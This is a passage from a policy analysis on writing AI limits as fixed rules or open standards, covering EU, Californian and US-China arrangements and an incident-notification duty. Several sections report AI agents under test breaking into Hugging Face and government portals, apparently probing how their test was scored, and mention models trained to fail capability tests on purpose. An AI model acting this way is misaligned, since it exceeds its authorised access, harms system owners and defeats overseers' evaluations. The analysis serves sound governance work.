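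The presumption also depends on facts that the provider supplies. Signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complained that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They also wanted it to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

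The Commission has a further difficulty with models below the line, because the compute presumption gives their providers no reason to notify it. American antitrust officials could still challenge small mergers after firms no longer had to report them, but they hardly ever did. The Commission may likewise rarely use its power to designate smaller models unless it has another source of information about them.

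### A standard that hardens into rules

A regulator can also begin with an open-ended duty and fill in the details as it learns. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended this for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones. For example, an early principle might say that such systems should be safe and secure, and a later rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. They advised policymakers to start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build regulators' expertise. They said requirements should then probably become more rule-based over time.

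The advice rests on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change quickly
- many safety practices are still new
- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and information
- regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertain regulation

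Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. The assumptions are also in tension with each other. If developers' incentives are poor and regulators know little, a developer can interpret an open principle in its own favour without anyone noticing, so close oversight has to accompany the principles from the start. Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press suggests that the EU does not yet have such oversight.

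The EU has nevertheless followed something like this path. The Act sets open duties, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 spells out ways to meet them. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. One measure requires providers to define who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turned that measure into a detailed checklist, a little over two years after the Act made managing risk a broad legal duty.

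The checklist consists of recommendations, so a provider may have other ways to comply. It also illustrates Schuett and colleagues' concern that specific rules can encourage box-ticking, since a company could assign every role on the list and still release a dangerous model.

Enforcement can also make a standard work more like a rule. When the AI Office asks a provider about outside evaluators, the provider learns what the office expects. The office is also seeking expert advice on "embedded" evaluations of systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

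California and New York both define frontier models by a fixed amount of training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, uses the same compute figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

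California's figure is a definition rather than a presumption, so the law covers a developer above it even if the developer shows that its model is harmless, and no official can designate a dangerous model below it. This makes the law more predictable than the EU's but easier to get around. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change.

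A covered developer's duties are much more open-ended. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it, so the company writes its own detailed rules. It can change them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This uses the developer's knowledge, as Schuett and colleagues wanted, but nothing guarantees that the rules will get stricter with experience. A company under commercial pressure may loosen them, and the state can object more easily when a company breaks its rules than when it writes weak ones.

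Rival states can make a standard more precise only by agreeing on each new definition, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for "tested in an ABM mode".

### The evaded line with a backstop

In the invented example, the middle line, once evaded, missed six dangerous projects a year and stopped 12 harmless ones, a loss of 132 units. Suppose the two governments add a clause forbidding any project below the line that poses substantially the same danger as the projects above it. A joint body with members from both applies the clause. It catches three of the six missed projects but wrongly stops three more harmless ones, so the yearly loss falls to 3 × 20 + 15 = 75 units.

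| Arrangement | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects stopped | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral panel, standard | 1 | 9 | 29 |
| Middle line, nobody evades it | 2 | 12 | 52 |
| Evaded middle line with a backstop and a joint body | 3 | 15 | 75 |
| Each state judges itself, standard | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| Evaded middle line alone | 6 | 12 | 132 |

The joint body does not have to be very good for the backstop to be worthwhile. It catches only half of what the line misses, and half of its verdicts are wrong, but each correct verdict saves 20 units and each wrong one loses 1.

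But the body can act only if both governments agree. If it deadlocks over every project, the loss returns to 132 units, which is worse than letting each state judge itself. Partial deadlock is more likely, because a government may give up a harmless project it barely values but refuse to give up a dangerous one it values highly. If the body still stops the three harmless projects but deadlocks over one of the three dangerous ones, the loss is 95 units. With two deadlocks it is 115, and with three it is 135, slightly worse than having no backstop. The body is therefore better than self-judging with one deadlock a year, but not with two.

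The agreement can set what happens when the two governments deadlock. If a project has to wait until both governments clear it, the state that wants to run it has to persuade the other. But a hostile government could then object to every project its rival proposes, so governments would probably refuse such terms.

They might accept them for a narrow band just below the line. Suppose the band contains the four redesigned projects and two harmless ones, and the body deadlocks over all six. None goes ahead, and the loss is 2 × 20 + 14 = 54 units. But the bottom of the band is now the line. If the states can shrink the four projects below it without making them less dangerous, the loss rises to 134 units. A band helps only to the extent that further shrinking removes the danger or becomes too expensive.

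Stopping an evasive project may also be too mild a response. A state loses little by trying to evade the line if the worst outcome is losing a project that the line would have forbidden anyway. The American tax penalties address this problem, and their lower rate for disclosed arrangements gives people a reason to come forward. Two governments could similarly agree to respond more lightly to a borderline project that its owner declares before starting it.

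Disputes could still cancel the gain. At 200 units per serious dispute, the backstop is better than the evaded line alone if it causes no more than about one extra dispute every three and a half years, and better than the self-judged standard if it causes no more than one every eight years. An advisory panel like the British one might help with borderline cases, since a government could accept an outside opinion without conceding that its rival had been right. But neither government would have to follow the panel's opinion, so the panel would do little about the projects that either state most wanted to keep.

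## Choose the form for limits on AI between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about AI incidents, but the texts they published don't define "incident". They still have to choose between fixed terms, open terms and a mixture of the two.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. In Lima later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear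 weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the new talks, and reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

President Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Before the first session, the analyst Paul Triolo doubted that it would solve any major problem but thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). China's Commerce Ministry announced that the session took place as part of trade talks, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The next session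 was due by the end of November.

The main announcement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

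The difference in names is mostly a matter of taste, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. But researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and in that sense no SI incident has ever happened. The White House stated that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, while a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice (Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). A binding text would have to define the term, or a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could rely on the narrower meaning.

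In a November speech, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about "serious" incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The September texts did not include the word "serious". If the final wording does, each government will have to decide which of its own incidents are serious.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure AI always stays under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it.

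The most specific result comes from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day, not from a joint text. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. An AI system that picks a single target without human involvement would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

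"Human control" is a standard in either version. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's recommendation is involved in the decisions, but people could argue about whether she controls them. A strike may also seem minor to the state that launches it and major to the state it hits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Each government would presumably judge its own forces, whose procedures are secret.

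### Proposals for firmer limits

Many researchers and campaigners want much more than this. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Its supporters want prohibitions clear enough for outsiders to verify. Their examples include bans on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons and on releasing systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

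Some of these examples meet the Call's own test much better than others. A government could verify a ban on self-copying systems only by testing its rival's models, and the rival may not allow that. The Call offers examples rather than treaty text, so governments would still have to do the hardest part of the drafting.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a full draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and any further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup>. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for.

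That cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. The EU and California ask companies above their thresholds to take precautions, but this treaty would stop companies from exceeding its cap. The largest existing models are far above the cap, so both governments would have to give up something their companies do now.

Better algorithms would soon let dangerous models fit under the draft's compute cap, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The draft's most exact limit therefore depends on a much less exact one, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can decide whether a mathematician's paper brings superintelligence closer.

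Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on threats instead of a treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that saw its rival bidding aggressively for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. If each state expects this, neither should make such a bid. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

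Critics think the trigger is unclear. Under nuclear deterrence, states respond to an attack, which is hard to mistake once it happens, whereas identifying an "aggressive bid" requires a judgment about where a rival's research is heading. Companies already use AI systems for part of their AI research, and that part grows gradually, so there may be no single day on which a normal programme turns into a bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states spell out the steps of escalation and make their projects more transparent to each other, which would help. However, a government that published an exact trigger would also tell its rival how far it could go. The earlier example of the builder suggests that vagueness deters only if the threatened response is large and the rival believes in it, and a rival may well doubt that a government would bomb a data centre based on a guess about its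 research.

Some doubt that the two governments will accept any of this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to allow talks. But that confidence would make it harder for him to accept a cap, because a cap would restrict the leading country more. Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins", while also proposing joint safeguards (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

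The Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen thinks China got what it wanted from the summits, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). In September, ThePrint quoted Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who expected limited results from the dialogue but thought jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important start. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed using the dialogue to find a way of defining urgent safety concerns and to discuss slowing the most advanced work.

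The record so far mostly supports the sceptics. Three summits in 2026 produced a dialogue, a channel and an oral account of an agreement on military AI. A new American rule on AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. But the sceptics mainly doubt a grand bargain, and their arguments are weaker against limits that would require neither government to give up much.

### Four candidate limits

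The table compares four limits that the two governments could try to agree on.

| Limit | Can they fix it in advance? | Who would judge it? | How could a state evade it? | How would it age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on training compute** | Yes, as a number | Inspectors with access to data centres, or else each state for itself | Train just under the cap, improve the model afterwards, or train abroad | Badly, as developers need less compute |
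| **Capability threshold** (no model that can do X) | Partly, if they agree on a test | Whoever runs the test | Train the model to fail the test, or prepare it for a different skill | Better than compute, but tests leak and go out of date |
| **Ban on AI control of nuclear launch** | Yes, as a named act | Each state for itself | Keep a person who approves whatever the system recommends | Well, though faster weapons leave the person less time |
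| **Duty to report incidents** | Partly, for known kinds of incident | Each state at first, but the victim often has evidence too | Avoid looking for incidents, or call them minor | Depends on how broad the wording is |

A compute cap has the clearest wording of the four, but it would require the most of both governments. It would also affect them unequally. If the largest American project uses 10<sup>27</sup> operations and the largest Chinese one uses 10<sup>26</sup>, a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would shrink the American project a thousandfold and the Chinese one a hundredfold. The United States would probably want something in return, and China might suspect that a country with better algorithms could do more with the same amount of compute.

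Computing power would also be difficult to count. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November partly because Chinese organisations can rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A state could do the same to train a forbidden model abroad, where inspectors might have no right to look. A cap is worth adopting if both governments come to believe that large models themselves threaten them, and if they let inspectors into their data centres, since otherwise each state would check its own compliance.

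A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely than a compute threshold. If the governments worry that a model could help somebody make a pathogen, they can test for that skill directly, however little compute the model used. But somebody has to run the test, and neither government will want to hand its best model to its rival. A developer can also train a model to perform badly when it recognises a test, and a state that judged its own models could do the same or choose an easy test.

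The dialogue may help here, because Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They could agree on a test long before agreeing on what to do with a model that passes it. For now, "no model that gives untrained people serious help in making a pathogen" would be a standard, which might work as a subject for private consultation but would be a poor trigger for retaliation.

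The ban on letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons is the easiest to agree on. It prohibits one act entirely and requires no measurement, so it has some of the advantages of the old rule against poison gas. It applies to a decision rather than a technology, so a new kind of AI would not make it obsolete. In Lima, the United States and China already accepted the principle that humans should control that decision.

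The weakness of a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is that neither side can see inside the other's command system. A state could also follow the wording but lose most of the benefit. If a system detects an attack, recommends a response and gives a president four minutes to accept it, a human has made the decision, but perhaps only in name. The two governments could add a few fixed requirements, such as two people who must each confirm a launch and at least one source of warning that does not depend on AI. Neither could verify these from outside, but a general who wanted to remove them would have to break a specific written promise. Because no government wants a computer to start a nuclear war by mistake, each has its own reason to comply. The ban may therefore change little, although it could restrain a government tempted to speed up its response in a crisis.

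The duty to report incidents does not restrict research or weapons. Unlike the other three, it also gives each government a reason to comply even when it would rather not. If a state secretly trains a large model, the evidence stays in its own data centre, but if its agent breaks into a foreign computer, some of the evidence is in the other country. The victim may trace the intrusion and ask why it received no warning. The duty is therefore the most promising of the four for a first agreement.

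### Writing the incident duty

The Straits Times quoted Stephen Wu, an investor, on what the September agreement leaves open. He asked what would count as an incident and which officials on each side would answer the channel. He suggested the theft of a model, a break-in carried out with AI and a market crash as possible incidents. His first question is about wording, and the drafters could answer it in three ways.

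| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| **Rule** | Each government shall notify the other of any unauthorised access by an AI agent to a system in the other country, within 48 hours of discovery. |
| **Standard** | Each government shall promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving AI. |
| **Combination** | The rule, plus a duty to notify the other promptly of any other AI incident that it could reasonably mistake for a deliberate attack, or that could do comparable harm there. |

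Two events from 2026 make a good test. Neither involved both countries, so the exercise imagines that they did.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage of it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably its own.

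If the platform had been Chinese, the rule would have required the American government to notify China by 22 July. The access was plainly unauthorised, and nobody would have needed to discuss how serious it was. But 22 July is nine days after the attack ended and six days after the victim announced it. In the meantime, Chinese officials would have known that hundreds of agents had attacked a Chinese company and might have traced some of them to the United States. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche worried about this situation, since it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate.

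The rule therefore needs a second deadline, for answering questions. If China asked on 16 July whether any American developer had been running agents that could have done this, the American government would have to ask its companies and reply within, say, 24 hours. Even a reply of "we are still checking, and we did not order it" would help. The rule should also start the clock when a developer has good reason to suspect its own agents, because OpenAI at first found only that its agents were probably responsible.

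Under the standard, almost everybody would call the break-in serious, but an official who wanted to avoid embarrassment could still describe it as a test that had gone wrong and did not need diplomatic attention. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, which would support that description. The word "promptly" is also open to interpretation. The full reports on the attack appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI's finding, and a government that waited for complete information could claim that it had been as prompt as possible.

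The other event did less obvious damage. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had got into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. One agent opened files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Suppose instead that a Chinese company's agent had opened files on an American government health portal.

Under the rule, China would have to report this within 48 hours of discovering it, even if the agent opened only a few unimportant files and copied nothing. The main doubt is over the word "unauthorised", because the company might argue that its agent needed no permission if the portal had left the files open to anyone with the right address. The two governments could reduce this doubt by making the rule cover any system that the operator had not told the agent to enter, which would be clear from the company's instructions.

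The standard would probably fail here. A Chinese official could honestly regard a few opened files as a minor fault, one of the many that software causes every day. American officials would probably see it differently. In 2019, American prosecutors charged members of a China-based hacking group with stealing the records of more than 78 million people from the health insurer Anthem, and an unexplained visit to a health portal would look like another such attack. The two governments would disagree about whether the incident was serious because only China would know that it was an accident, and the purpose of the notice is to tell the United States.

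The combination treats the two events as the rule does, but it also covers some cases the rule misses. If the health files were public, the rule would not apply, but China would still have to report the visit if Americans could reasonably mistake it for spying. Wu's other examples show more clearly what the open part adds.

| Incident affecting the other country | Rule | Standard | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
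| Break-in like the one at Hugging Face | Notice within 48 hours of the discovery | Notice, but with no clear deadline | Notice within 48 hours |
| Agent opens files on a health portal | Notice, unless the files were open to anyone | Depends on who judges | Notice in nearly every case |
| Criminals steal a dangerous model | No notice, unless an AI agent stole it | Notice, if the owner's government admits the theft | Notice, if the model could do comparable harm |
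| Trading agents cause a market crash | No notice | Notice, if the crash is bad enough | Notice, if the crash does comparable harm |

### Spies, and incidents nobody looks for

The rule's literal wording would require both governments to report their own spying. The United States and China both break into foreign computers and will presumably use AI agents to do it. Neither will notify the other within 48 hours of a successful operation. A rule that both sides expect to break from the first day would damage their trust in the rest of the agreement, so the drafters would have to exempt operations that a government has ordered.

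With that exemption, a government that sends a notice is claiming that nobody in it ordered the intrusion. A spy agency could misuse this by reporting a discovered operation as an accident. A fixed deadline makes that harder and makes honest notices easier to believe. A notice that arrives before the victim has detected anything is fairly convincing, because a spy would not warn the target, while one that arrives only after the victim has complained is worth much less. Requiring notice "promptly" instead gives up much of this benefit.

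The word "discovery" also creates a problem, because a government that never looks for incidents never has to report any. The drafters could add "or should have discovered", but that brings back an open-ended test which each government would apply to itself. A fixed requirement would work better, such as one that developers keep records of what their agents do outside the company and review those records every week. Each government would need domestic laws for this, since an agreement between states does not bind companies directly.

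Wu's question about who staffs each end of the channel matters as much as the wording. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A duty to answer within 24 hours would at least make such a refusal a breach. Bessent and He lead the dialogue as part of trade negotiations, and neither is an obvious person to call at night about an intrusion. If the channel depends on the trade talks, a quarrel over chips could also close it when it is most useful. The two governments would do better to each name an office with technical staff on duty at all hours.

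### Counting the cost of notices

A rule this broad produces many notices about minor incidents. Suppose that 40 AI incidents a year cross the border between the two countries, and five of them are serious. As in the earlier example, missing a serious incident counts as a loss of 20 units and a needless notice as a loss of 1. The rule covers four of the five serious incidents and 30 of the 35 minor ones, so it misses one serious incident and produces 30 needless notices, for a total loss of 20 + 30 = 50 units.

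The losses under the standard depend on how frank the governments are. For the two countries together, a notice is worth sending whenever the chance that the incident is serious exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. But a government that reports its own incident is embarrassed and bears only part of the danger. If the embarrassment counts as a loss of 5 units and the government expects to bear half of the 20-unit loss, it will send a notice only when the chance exceeds 50%. Suppose such reluctant governments report two of the five serious incidents and two minor ones. Under the combination, they report every incident the rule covers and have the same two-in-five chance of reporting the serious incident outside it.

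| Form of the duty | Serious incidents missed | Needless notices | Yearly cost | Yearly cost if a notice costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 1 | 30 | 50 | 23 |
| Standard, reluctant governments | 3 | 2 | 62 | 60.2 |
| Combination, reluctant governments | 0.6 on average | 30 | 42 | 15 |
| Standard, frank governments | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The combination is best for reluctant governments, but the standard would overtake it if minor incidents became twice as common. The combination's total loss would then be 72 units and the standard's 64. AI agents are spreading quickly, so this could happen within a year or two. If the governments agreed on a short form that gives the time, the system affected and the developer, the loss from a needless notice might fall from 1 unit to 0.1, as in the last column. Minor incidents would then have to become about 17 times as common before the standard caught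 up.

Too many notices may also lead officials to stop reading them, a problem these numbers don't include. The governments could limit this by sorting notices by a fixed feature, such as whether the system belongs to a government, a hospital or a power company. Notices about those systems would go to the duty officer, and the rest could go into a weekly list.

### When each form is best

The case for a rule is strongest now, while incidents are embarrassing and the two governments have no habit of reporting them. Agents have already gained unauthorised access more than once, so the drafters know what they are describing. The rule would lose its advantage over a standard if agents began probing foreign systems thousands of times a day, or if the most dangerous incidents were mostly of another kind, such as stolen models. It would also fail if either government refused to make its companies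 keep records.

A standard suits two governments whose officials speak often and believe each other. In the table, frank governments lose 5 units with the open term alone, but would lose 30 to needless notices with the combination. An open term can also cover an incident that nobody foresaw. But the United States and China are not close to this kind of trust, as Chan's judgment that a broad bargain is unlikely and the quarrel over chips both suggest. A few years of accurate notices could change that, and the two governments could then narrow the fixed part.

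Combining bright-line rules with an open standard is worth the longer text if the standard stays narrow and disputes over it don't affect the rules. Otherwise, one government might use the standard to demand information about every strange event in its rival's AI industry. China might ask about each new American military system, for example, arguing that it could do comparable harm. To prevent this, the agreement could let each government ask questions under the standard but treat only a missed 48-hour notice or a missed 24-hour reply as a breach. The governments would then discuss incidents under the standard, and neither would have grounds to retaliate over a disagreement about its meaning.

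The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar mixture in their 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to give advance notice of any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other, which is close to a rule. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. As in the combination above, the open duty applies to events that might be mistaken for an attack. The two governments were far from trusting each other, but both feared a misunderstanding more than embarrassment. How much of the 48-hour clause Washington and Beijing can accept will probably depend on whether they now feel the same about AI agents.
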